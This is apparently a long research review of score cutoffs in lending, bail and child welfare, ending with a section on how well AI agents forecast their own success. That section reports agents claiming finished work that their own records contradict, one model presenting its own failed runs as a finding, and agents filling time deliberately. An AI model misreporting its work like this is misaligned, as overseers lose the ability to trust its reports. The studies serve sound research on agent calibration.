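In the simplest model, each borrower applies to one lender chosen at random, and the ratio equals the share of lenders willing to lend below the cutoff. By 2012, 45% of lenders would accept a score between 620 and 639. About 40% of those would also accept a score below 620, so a borrower with a score of 610 had about an 18% chance of approval (0.45 × 0.40). Real borrowers can apply to several lenders, which would improve their chances.

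To find out what happened to the people affected, Laufer and Paciorek used a 2.5% random sample of Americans with a credit file, limited to those with scores between 530 and 730. The files contained a different credit score from the one lenders used, so the researchers could only estimate how likely each person was to be above 620 or 640. They therefore used *difference-in-differences* instead of a standard regression discontinuity. They measured how the gap in outcomes between people probably above the cutoffs and people probably below them changed as lenders raised their minimums from 2008 to 2011. This method removes any gap between the groups that stays constant over time.

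For people below the cutoffs, the tightening cut the chance of getting a mortgage in the next quarter by half a percentage point, about half the average chance of just under 1%. The effect shrank over time relative to the average but was still substantial four years later, so for many people the tightening did more than delay a mortgage by a few months.

Minimum credit scores also affected people who already had a mortgage. Those who kept access to new loans fell behind less often on their mortgages and other debts, probably because they could refinance. Lenders that turned away people they considered likely to miss payments may therefore have made them more likely to do so.

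Laufer and Paciorek estimate that minimum scores reduced the number of new mortgages across the whole market by about 2%. The Pew Charitable Trusts report a 73% fall in home-purchase loans to people with scores from 601 to 660, from 1.08 million in 2000 to 293,000 in 2024. The figures are compatible because Laufer and Paciorek isolate the effect of the cutoffs on all borrowers, most of whom have scores far above any minimum. Pew's figure covers only low scorers and includes every cause of the fall, such as higher fees, fewer risky loan products and weaker demand. Pew attributes most of the fall to tighter standards, since the share of adults with scores in the 600s fell only slightly.

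Pew also reports that missed mortgage payments are near a 25-year low. A strict cutoff would produce that result even if it turned away many people who would have repaid.

### Cutoffs for credit cards

Credit-card companies often use credit scores to decide whether to approve people and how much they can borrow. A bank might offer a $3,000 limit to someone with a score of 679 and $5,000 to someone with 680. *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions to Consumers Who Want to Borrow?* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2018) found 743 such jumps in data on 8.5 million American credit cards.

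Among people with scores of 660 or less, each extra dollar of credit limit raised total card borrowing by almost 60 cents after a year. Total borrowing did not rise among people with scores above 740, who put more debt on the new card but owed correspondingly less on others. But banks gained most from raising high scorers' limits, since larger limits for low scorers led to more losses. So when banks' own borrowing costs fell, they had the most reason to offer extra credit to the people least likely to borrow more.

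A bank's cutoff can also affect other lenders. In *The Extension of Credit with Non-Exclusive Contracts and Sequential Banking Externalities*, De Giorgi, Drenik and Seira study a Mexican bank that used credit-score cutoffs of 670 and 700 for new cards. The average approved card had a limit of 15,667 pesos, about $940, which added roughly a third to the applicants' existing credit limits. If the new card leads someone to default on an older loan, the lender that made that loan bears the loss. Mexican law doesn't let that lender raise its interest rate or cancel the loan because of how the customer handles other debts. A bank that sets its cutoff with the cost-ratio formula will probably count only its own losses, and so approve some people whose new debts cost other banks more than it earns from them.

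The study also shows how much data a researcher may have to discard. De Giorgi and colleagues began with 604,509 applications. They dropped those from the bank's existing customers, whom the bank approved so freely that the approval rate did not jump at the cutoff. They also dropped the months in which the bank was testing several nearby cutoffs at once. These and other exclusions left 106,444 applications, of which they kept only those within 30 points of the cutoff. The results therefore apply to new customers near the cutoff, who were a minority of the people applying for cards.

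### What replaced 620

Fannie Mae has dropped its minimum credit score of 620 for most of its loans. Its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed the minimum for applications that lenders entered into the company's automated system, Desktop Underwriter, on or after 16 November 2025. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025).

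Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) describe the cutoff that replaced the credit score as a "minimum credit risk standard", based on the system's own analysis of the borrower's credit record. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates both companies, told National Mortgage News, in *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*, that the change did not relax lending standards. It said the wording had to change because the companies would soon accept more than one kind of score. A score of 620 on one scale may not indicate the same risk as 620 on another. In April 2026, Fannie Mae (2026) began accepting VantageScore 4.0, a competitor to FICO.

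The 620 minimum still applies elsewhere. Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026), updated in November, requires at least 620 for fixed-rate loans that a person reviews without the automated system, and 640 for adjustable-rate ones. It also requires 620 for loans that federal agencies insure. The score still affects the fees on every loan. Lenders can keep their own minimums too. *Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates*, a notice from Pennymac, a large buyer of loans, still required 620 for one refinancing programme.

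The new standard may treat borrowers more accurately, because it uses details of the credit record that a single score hides. Someone with a score of 610 who has long paid rent and loans on time might now qualify. But it will be harder for her to learn how far she is from a standard inside Fannie Mae's model than it was to learn that she was ten points short of 620. Outsiders may get some help from internal risk measures that, according to Sinnock (2026) in *BofA*, the companies have begun to publish and Bank of America recommends adding to models that forecast missed payments.

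Early figures don't yet show whether the change let more people borrow. Inside Mortgage Finance's *GSE Sellers Gradually Expand Credit Box* found that borrowers with scores from 620 to 699 took out 22.08% of the home-purchase loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bundled for investors in the first quarter of 2026, up from 21.46% in the previous quarter, but those borrowers already met the old minimum. In the second quarter, the average score across Fannie Mae's loans was 753 and the serious delinquency rate was 0.58%, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Purchase Volume Jumps 33% In Second Quarter*, but these figures mostly reflect loans made years earlier. A better test would compare the number of new loans just below 620 with the number just above it, before and after November 2025. If lenders have stopped using 620 as a cutoff, the jump in loans at that score should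 disappear.

### European law on scores and decisions

When one company produces a score and another applies the cutoff, it may be unclear which of them made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this question in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau (C-634/21). A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

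Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer with a low score.

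The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which usually doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. The bureau would have no duty to explain its calculation.

The court didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply. Approval rates near a cutoff could help settle that. If a bank approves 5% of applicants just below a score and 90% just above it, the bank is relying heavily on the score, even if its written policy is to consider each case as a whole. A rise from 50% to 55% would suggest that other information matters more.

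A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what a company must explain (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

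When a score has a cutoff, that kind of explanation requires knowing the cutoff. A bureau can tell a customer that paying off one card would raise her score by 15 points, but only the lender or phone company can tell her whether that would have been enough.

### Effects far from the line

A regression discontinuity can give a convincing estimate of what a cutoff does to people who barely miss it, but it gives little guidance about anyone else. Agarwal and colleagues could see how much this matters because they had hundreds of cutoffs across the range of credit scores. If they had studied only cutoffs above 740, they would have concluded that higher credit limits don't lead people to borrow more, which is badly wrong for people with scores below 660.

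A lender that wants to lower its minimum score from 620 to 560 has the same problem, since it has no repayment records for people with scores that low. A small change, say to 610, is a safer guess, and after a year or two the lender would have the records it needs to judge the next step.

A lender that wants an answer sooner has to approve some people well below its cutoff, preferably at random, as the online lender Monedo did in Spain. Even this experiment would not show what would happen if every lender dropped its minimum score at once. Borrowers turned down by one lender could then go to any other, more buyers would compete for the same houses, and prices might rise even for people whose scores are far from the cutoff.

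## Human review of scores: trials and field studies

Organisations often answer criticism of a cutoff by saying that a person makes the final decision. UnitedHealth says this of its physicians, and until 2024 Louisiana could have said it of its parole board. This answers the criticism only if reviewers depart from the score mainly when it is wrong. How often they agree with the score doesn't show whether they do, because a judge who agrees with nine recommendations in ten may be copying them or may have reached the same conclusions independently. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what the judge would have decided without the score.

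### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the use of risk scores at the hearings where a court commissioner decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be freed before trial (*cash bail*) or can leave without a deposit (a *signature bond*). From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received a report from the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly selected half of cases. The report contained scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new crime and of a missed court date, a warning flag for violent crime, and a recommendation. The commissioner was free to accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results.

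Researchers could calculate the recommendation even when the commissioner never saw it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,891 first arrests in the trial's interim data.

| | Report withheld | Report shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail given | 9.4% | 7.4% |
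| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The commissioner's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases where the commissioner had not seen it. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. A court that looked only at hearings with a report would find 75% agreement and might greatly overestimate the tool's influence.

The trial could also test whether decisions became more accurate, even though nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 people. Without the report, 750 get signature bonds, of whom 150 commit new crimes and 600 don't. With the report, 730 get signature bonds, of whom 140 commit new crimes and 590 don't. The report has prevented ten mistaken releases. But because people were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number who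 would behave well on a signature bond, and ten fewer of them received one with the report. The report has therefore also caused ten needless demands for bail, leaving the total number of errors unchanged.

In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error. The full trial also found no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the report and 27% without it. Decisions did move somewhat towards the scores. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got signature bonds when the commissioner had the report and 58% without it.

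Griffin and colleagues' best guesses at an explanation are that the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County and that bail itself had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even perfect use of a perfect forecast could have prevented few crimes.

Following every recommendation would probably have been worse than leaving the decision to the commissioner. In a preprint of the same paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) estimate that doing so would have led to substantially more needless bail, especially for non-white people. Their data favour the commissioner for missed court dates if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release, and for violent crime even if it is only 0.35 times as bad. These results depend on the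 recommendation's cutoff as well as the forecast, so a more lenient cutoff on the same scores might have done better.

### The same tool with stricter judges

In a second trial of the tool, in four Utah counties, judges were much stricter than its recommendations. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 first arrests. The judges held no hearing and decided from an electronic file with the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal records they looked up and, for a random half of defendants, the tool's scores and recommendation.

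The recommendation was release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases in both Dane County and Utah. When they did not see the recommendation, the Dane County commissioner released 75% of people without cash bail and the Utah judges released 18%. Showing the Utah judges the recommendation reduced the share of cases in which they disagreed with it from about 58% to 52%. This six-point drop was much the same as in Dane County, even though Utah had far more disagreement to reduce. Of the people in Utah recommended for release without cash bail, 72% had to post bail when the judge saw the recommendation, compared with 80% when the judge did not.

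*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, similarly concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Kentucky judges and the value of cover

A recommendation can affect decisions even when it contains no new information about risk. Kentucky judges set bail after a few minutes on the phone with a court employee, who could tell them whether the defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. The levels came from a checklist of up to 24 points, but judges did not hear the number. In June 2011 a new state law left the checklist unchanged but recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, meaning below 14 points. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

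*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this could explain some of the rise. Albright estimates that judges had already considered it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the study estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions near the cutoff by 4.6 to 6.2 points, from a base of 16%.

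Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk points. Judges hardly needed a risk level to see that these defendants were low risk, so they probably weren't responding to new information. Albright argues that the recommendation shielded judges from blame. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake is visible only when the judge releases someone who then commits a crime or misses court.

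In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when:

P(misconduct if released) × cost of misconduct > P(detention if bail is set) × cost of detention

This calculation counts only the harm the judge expects to suffer personally. Suppose half of defendants can't pay, and the judge would suffer ten times as much from a released defendant's crime as from a needless detention. The judge will demand money from anyone with a risk above 5%. If the law shifts half of the blame for such a crime away from the judge, the cutoff rises to 10%, even though the forecasts haven't changed.

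Kentucky's legislators set the cutoff at 14 points, far from existing practice. A cutoff of 4 would have matched the share of people who were already getting no money bail. Judges, who faced no penalty for ignoring the scores, moved only part of the way toward the new cutoff. The Intercept (2020) reports that Megan Stevenson, the economist who criticised TIGER, found that more than half of the reform's initial effect had disappeared by early 2016.

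The recommendation also opened a racial gap. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that it raised lenient decisions by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated the two groups similarly at the same risk level. Most of the gap came from differences between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright allowed for each judge responding differently, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges in racially mixed counties may have responded less because they expected less political protection from the law. But the pattern also weakened when Albright accounted for whether a county was rural, so race may not be the reason. The main text of the 2025 version leaves out the racial comparison.

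### Virginia judges with other aims

Virginia judges sentencing people for certain felonies received a risk score with a cutoff, below which an alternative to prison or jail was recommended. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but they found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that people with higher scores received longer sentences, people with lower scores received shorter ones, and judges used the scores less over time.

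The judges departed from the advice in a consistent way. They were often lenient with young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. A study that measures only reoffending will count this leniency as a prediction error, even though the judge may have understood the risk and thought that a 19-year-old deserved another chance.

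Judges seem to have risked little by departing from the score. Garrett and Monahan observe in *Judging Risk* that criminal justice lacks detailed rules on how courts should use risk assessments or review decisions that involve them. They found that Virginia judges varied greatly in how they used the scores and disagreed about their value.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities across Virginia as a whole. But in the courts that appeared to use the scores most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. In Kentucky, by contrast, the racial gap grew where judges resisted the recommendation.

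### Screeners who saw the wrong score

The best evidence that reviewers can correct a model comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the removal score was 18 or more, the call carried a "mandatory" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Of the reviewers described here, these workers faced the highest formal barrier to overriding the model.

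For more than a year, some of the model's inputs wrongly appeared as zero, so the software sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Workers paid attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but after the tool's introduction the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label.

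Workers investigated 66% of all calls displayed as mandatory but 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake, so they did not follow the label blindly. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Caseworkers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose score should have been higher and 15% of the others, so the workers' extra concern seems to have been justified.

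The workers could do this without noticing a fault, as long as they gave weight to what the caller said and to the county's records, which still showed the correct history when the model's inputs did not. They also had time to look, and had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later would do as well. Even these workers investigated most of the calls that were wrongly given the mandatory label.

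### Why reviewers follow some scores and ignore others

Psychologists have documented both kinds of failure. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a model after seeing it make mistakes. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have found automation bias mostly in tasks such as flying a plane or reading a scan, where a person could in principle find the right answer, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasts of behaviour, where even the best model is often wrong. For example, a judge who sees several "low-risk" defendants arrested again may stop trusting the score, even if it is well calibrated.

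The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. If clinicians would get 20 of 100 cases wrong unaided, they would get about 25 wrong when given wrong advice. They would still reject the advice in most cases, but the extra errors matter when software advises on thousands of patients.

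Experiments disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automated advice. The question matters for pretrial hearings, which last two to five minutes, as Esthappan (2025) notes in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*.

People can also follow a score that they don't trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, and lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the reasons for relying on a system. This fits the field studies well. Kentucky's judges moved towards the recommendation when it protected them, and Allegheny's screeners departed from the score when they had other evidence and time to consider it. Virginia's judges set the score aside when they cared about something it did not measure.

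### Informed and biased overrides

An override can add information, if the reviewer knows something relevant that the model doesn't, such as that the defendant has just entered treatment, or bias, if the reviewer reacts to something irrelevant, such as race. Comparing outcomes may not distinguish the two. In Utah, among defendants recommended for release whose judges did not see the recommendation, 14.0% of those given cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. The judges may have spotted people who were riskier than their scores indicated. But time in jail can also prevent crimes, or lead to them by making someone lose a job, so the figures don't separate the judges' insight from the effect of their decisions.

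Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a better test and applied it to bail judges in a large American city. It compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge doesn't look skilled just for jailing more people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them miss court or commit a crime. The judge's overrides improved the results if 16 of the algorithm's 80 safest defendants would have done so, and worsened them if only 11 would have. Because the judge will have jailed some of the algorithm's 80, the researchers have to estimate how those people would have behaved, partly from the results of other judges with similar cases.

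By this test, only about 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The test counts only misconduct, so a judge who knowingly shows mercy to young people, as in Virginia, will do badly on it.

In Albright's study, Black defendants began to receive harsher bail than white defendants with the same score when the recommendation was introduced, and only below the cutoff. If the gap had always existed, judges might have been responding to facts missing from the checklist. But for unrecorded differences between defendants to explain a gap that appeared with the recommendation, they would have to have changed at the same time. This is good evidence that uneven use of the recommendation caused the gap, but not that individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently.

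### The case for discretion and the case for rules

The case for discretion is that no model has all the relevant facts. Allegheny's screeners caught errors that a fully automatic system would have acted on, and a faulty input can affect thousands of cases before anyone finds it. In Dane County, the commissioner's decisions led to fewer needless demands for bail than following the tool's recommendations would have.

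Defenders of rules can accept all of this and still argue that the average override is poor. They can point to the 90% of judges who did no better than the algorithm, and to Kentucky, where two defendants with the same score could get different bail because they lived in different counties. Albright (2024) finds that Black defendants in Kentucky were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient terms. It calculates that if the recommendation alone had determined bail, the gap would have been 3.3 points, due to Black defendants' higher average scores.

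The two sets of results are compatible. Allegheny's workers could see correct records while the model used wrong ones, whereas a bail judge with a few minutes and a short file often has little to add. Discretion is therefore easiest to defend when reviewers have evidence that the model lacks and time to examine it. An organisation can check whether reviewers use discretion well by recording the reason for each override and comparing outcomes by reviewer. A strict rule would prevent judges who beat the algorithm from improving on its decisions, and a policy of trusting all human review would fail to identify the judges who do not beat it.

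### Reviewers who work under targets

None of these studies tested people whose employer measured them by how closely their decisions matched the forecast, as NaviHealth did with its case managers. In a laboratory, researchers know the right answer and can give wrong advice at random, but participants won't lose their jobs for rejecting it. Court data come from real decisions with serious consequences, but judges have unusual independence. A Kentucky judge could dismiss a recommendation in two words and answered to voters rather than to a supervisor.

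How researchers assign scores in a trial may affect how people use them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses Dane County's data to simulate how these choices could change the scores' measured effect on judges. A nurse who sees forecasts for half of her patients may begin to apply what she learns from them to the other half, which would make the forecasts' influence look smaller than it is.

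The Kentucky law reduced the personal consequences judges faced for one decision, and they made that decision more often. A length-of-stay target increases the personal consequences case managers face for approving days beyond the forecast, so Albright's model suggests they will approve fewer of them, even if they think the forecast is wrong. The model can't predict how many fewer. The closest comparison is Allegheny, where workers regularly sought approval to depart from a mandatory label, but their supervisors judged each call separately and did not hold them to a monthly total.

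A researcher could use NaviHealth's own records to estimate the effect of the tighter target the company set in 2023. The study would compare patients in the same condition and with the same forecast, to see whether case managers referred more of them for possible denial after the change. Other changes that year could also explain a rise.

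## How well AI agents predict their own success: experiments

At NaviHealth, software produced the forecast, managers set the 1% target, coordinators decided which stays to refer, and physicians refused the extra days. A single AI agent working on a task can make the forecast, pick the cutoff and act on it.

An AI agent asked to fix a bug may give up after 20 minutes because it expects to fail. It may report that the bug is fixed because it expects the new code to work, or skip a last test because it thinks a new fault is unlikely. Each decision implies a forecast and a cutoff, even if the agent states neither.

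Usually no outside party has validated an agent's forecast of its own success for use as a cutoff for action. Benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI models, measure how many bugs a model can fix, but not whether the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success succeed 80% of the time. A developer would need to know that before letting the agent decide when to stop.

The agent's effort also affects whether its forecast comes true. If an agent gives itself a 20% chance and stops, it will certainly fail, and the record will seem to confirm its low forecast. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to spend different lengths of time on the same tasks. On one computer task, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. If it had stopped at 36% because it expected to fail, nobody would have learned that it could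 succeed. But asking agents to work longer, typically 16 times as long, raised the score on only about a quarter of tasks and made no difference on nearly two-thirds.

Experiments have tested whether the probabilities of success that agents state match their results, whether these estimates become more accurate as the work proceeds, and whether the agents' choices are consistent with them.

### Forecasts before a task starts

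In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. The questions tested recall of facts, which a model has either learned or not. To succeed, an agent must complete a long series of steps, any of which can go wrong.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems, then had them attempt the problems separately. They warned the models in the prompt that a wrong forecast could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model was *overconfident*, meaning its average forecast was higher than its success rate. Most models were still better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them. Newer and larger models were generally no better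 at forecasting, although the Claude models became less overconfident as their general ability rose.

The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve a short problem before giving its forecast. The results may therefore understate how well the same models forecast in normal use.

Longer tasks avoid this difficulty. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 software repairs that typically required changes to several files. A second copy of each model read the task and the existing code, without running anything, and estimated the chance that the working copy would succeed. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, but it completed 22% of the tasks. Its AUC was 0.53, hardly better than chance. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 did somewhat better, at 0.62 and 0.64, though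 with only 100 tasks these figures are uncertain.

Asking several models for a forecast helped little. Before the work began, all three agreed in 87 of the 100 cases on whether the repair would succeed, but they were right in only about 11 of those. Their agreement mostly reflected a shared tendency to forecast success.

An organisation can use a separate statistical model instead of the agent's own forecast. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) describes one that estimates the chance of success from features of the task and from which AI model and supporting software the agent uses. It gave useful forecasts for tasks and model-software combinations that were not in its training data. But some of its inputs came from the task's test cases and correct solution, and a developer who needs a bug fixed doesn't have the solution yet.

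### Forecasts while the agent works

An agent learns more about a task as it works, so its forecasts ought to improve. Kaddour and colleagues had copies of each model examine the unfinished work at three points, then had another copy judge the finished repair.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
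| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work was finished | 73% | 77% | 61% |

The forecasts moved closer to the true success rates for most of the work, but they fell for successful and failed attempts alike. The average forecasts for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more on successful attempts.

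Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's forecasts averaged 17%, so at least two-thirds of them must have been below 50%. A cutoff that stopped work below 50% would have ended most of the attempts that went on to succeed.

The jump at the end may have come from a difference in the information the copies had. Those judging unfinished work had the steps taken so far, including false starts, while the final reviewer had only the task, the code and a finished repair that looked plausible.

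Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern on 499 other software repairs, where they asked the working agent to forecast its own success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, so they became better at telling the two apart at first, but later became worse at it than when they started. Most of the OpenAI models improved at this as they worked, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

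It is unclear why confidence fell in one study and rose in the other, because the two used different models and tasks, and in one of them the forecaster was not the agent doing the work. Neither study found that forecasts reliably improved during a task.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how soon agents recognise that they will fail. The researchers tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. They recorded complete runs, replayed each one up to successive points, and asked the same model either to estimate a range for how much more budget it would need or to say that the task had become impossible. On failed runs, the models still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of the change in these ratings came in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would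 save little.

### Declaring a task finished

An agent that wrongly stops leaves visibly unfinished work, but one that wrongly declares success may leave a fault that nobody looks for. The second mistake was much more likely in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments. Across all methods, the models predicted at least a 70% chance of success for 62% of the failed repairs, but a chance below 30% for only 11% of the successful ones.

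Kaddour and colleagues reduced the problem by telling some reviewers to look for bugs before giving a forecast, instead of just asking whether the repair was correct. In one case, a repair that was supposed to add a library identifier to search results failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still drop the identifier, and gave it 25%.

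A developer who accepted every repair with a forecast of 70% or more would have accepted 72% of the failed repairs if the forecasts followed an ordinary review, and 45% if they followed a search for bugs. The search for bugs cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

Searching for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 points on failed ones, so it did not help distinguish them. A simple formula fitted to past results corrected the overconfidence better, reducing the average gap between forecasts and results to about one percentage point. But the AUC remained 0.58, so most of the corrected forecasts would be near the average success rate of 35%, and a developer would still not know which repairs to trust. The bug search seemed more informative for Gemini and Claude, though the sample was too small to be sure.

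Agents also report success when evidence of failure is available to them. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes coding agents that were asked to build other agents. Both the builders and the agents they built claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted the claim. Some of the code looked complete but did nothing when run.

One possible cause is the kind of feedback agents receive. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on business software, where faulty code produces an error message but a poor business decision usually doesn't. The agent almost always reported success. In one case it assumed, with no evidence in the system, that damaged LED boards had to be kept in a fridge, and its code ran without errors. The paper suggests that training on programming tasks may teach models to treat a task as done once the code runs.

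A model reviewing its own work may also favour it. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than those of a model from another company, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident whichever model had made the repairs, so favouritism can't be the main explanation for their overconfidence. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output and could be more biased, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

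Newer models still misjudge their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a pilot experiment to run. The agent set a limit too low, and 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. For a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch tested six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch did not ask the models for probabilities, so these results show poor judgement of finished work but don't measure calibration.

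### Estimates of time and cost

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested time forecasts on more recent models. They asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, including exam questions, programming, office work and research. The agents then did the tasks in separate sessions with no time limit, so they could not adjust their pace to match a forecast. In a different experiment, the researchers told the agents how long to work. The typical error in the table is the factor by which a forecast was too high or too low.

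| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median time taken | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Typical error | 2.6 times | 2.9 times | 3.8 times |
| Runs within 5% of a requested time | 4% | 63% | 39% |

GPT-6 Astra was much better at working for a set time than at forecasting how long it would need, partly because an agent that finishes early can fill the remaining time. Among 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, 14 included deliberate waiting after the work appeared finished, and 74 re-checked earlier work near the end. An agent could also fill time to make its own forecasts come true, so accurate forecasts would not prove that it had judged the task well.

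An earlier study, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), found larger errors. Across 68 tasks, models from four families gave forecasts that were four to seven times too long, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. The smaller errors in *AgentTime* may reflect better models, but its tasks were also longer, and a forecast of several minutes is less likely to be far off when the work takes that long.

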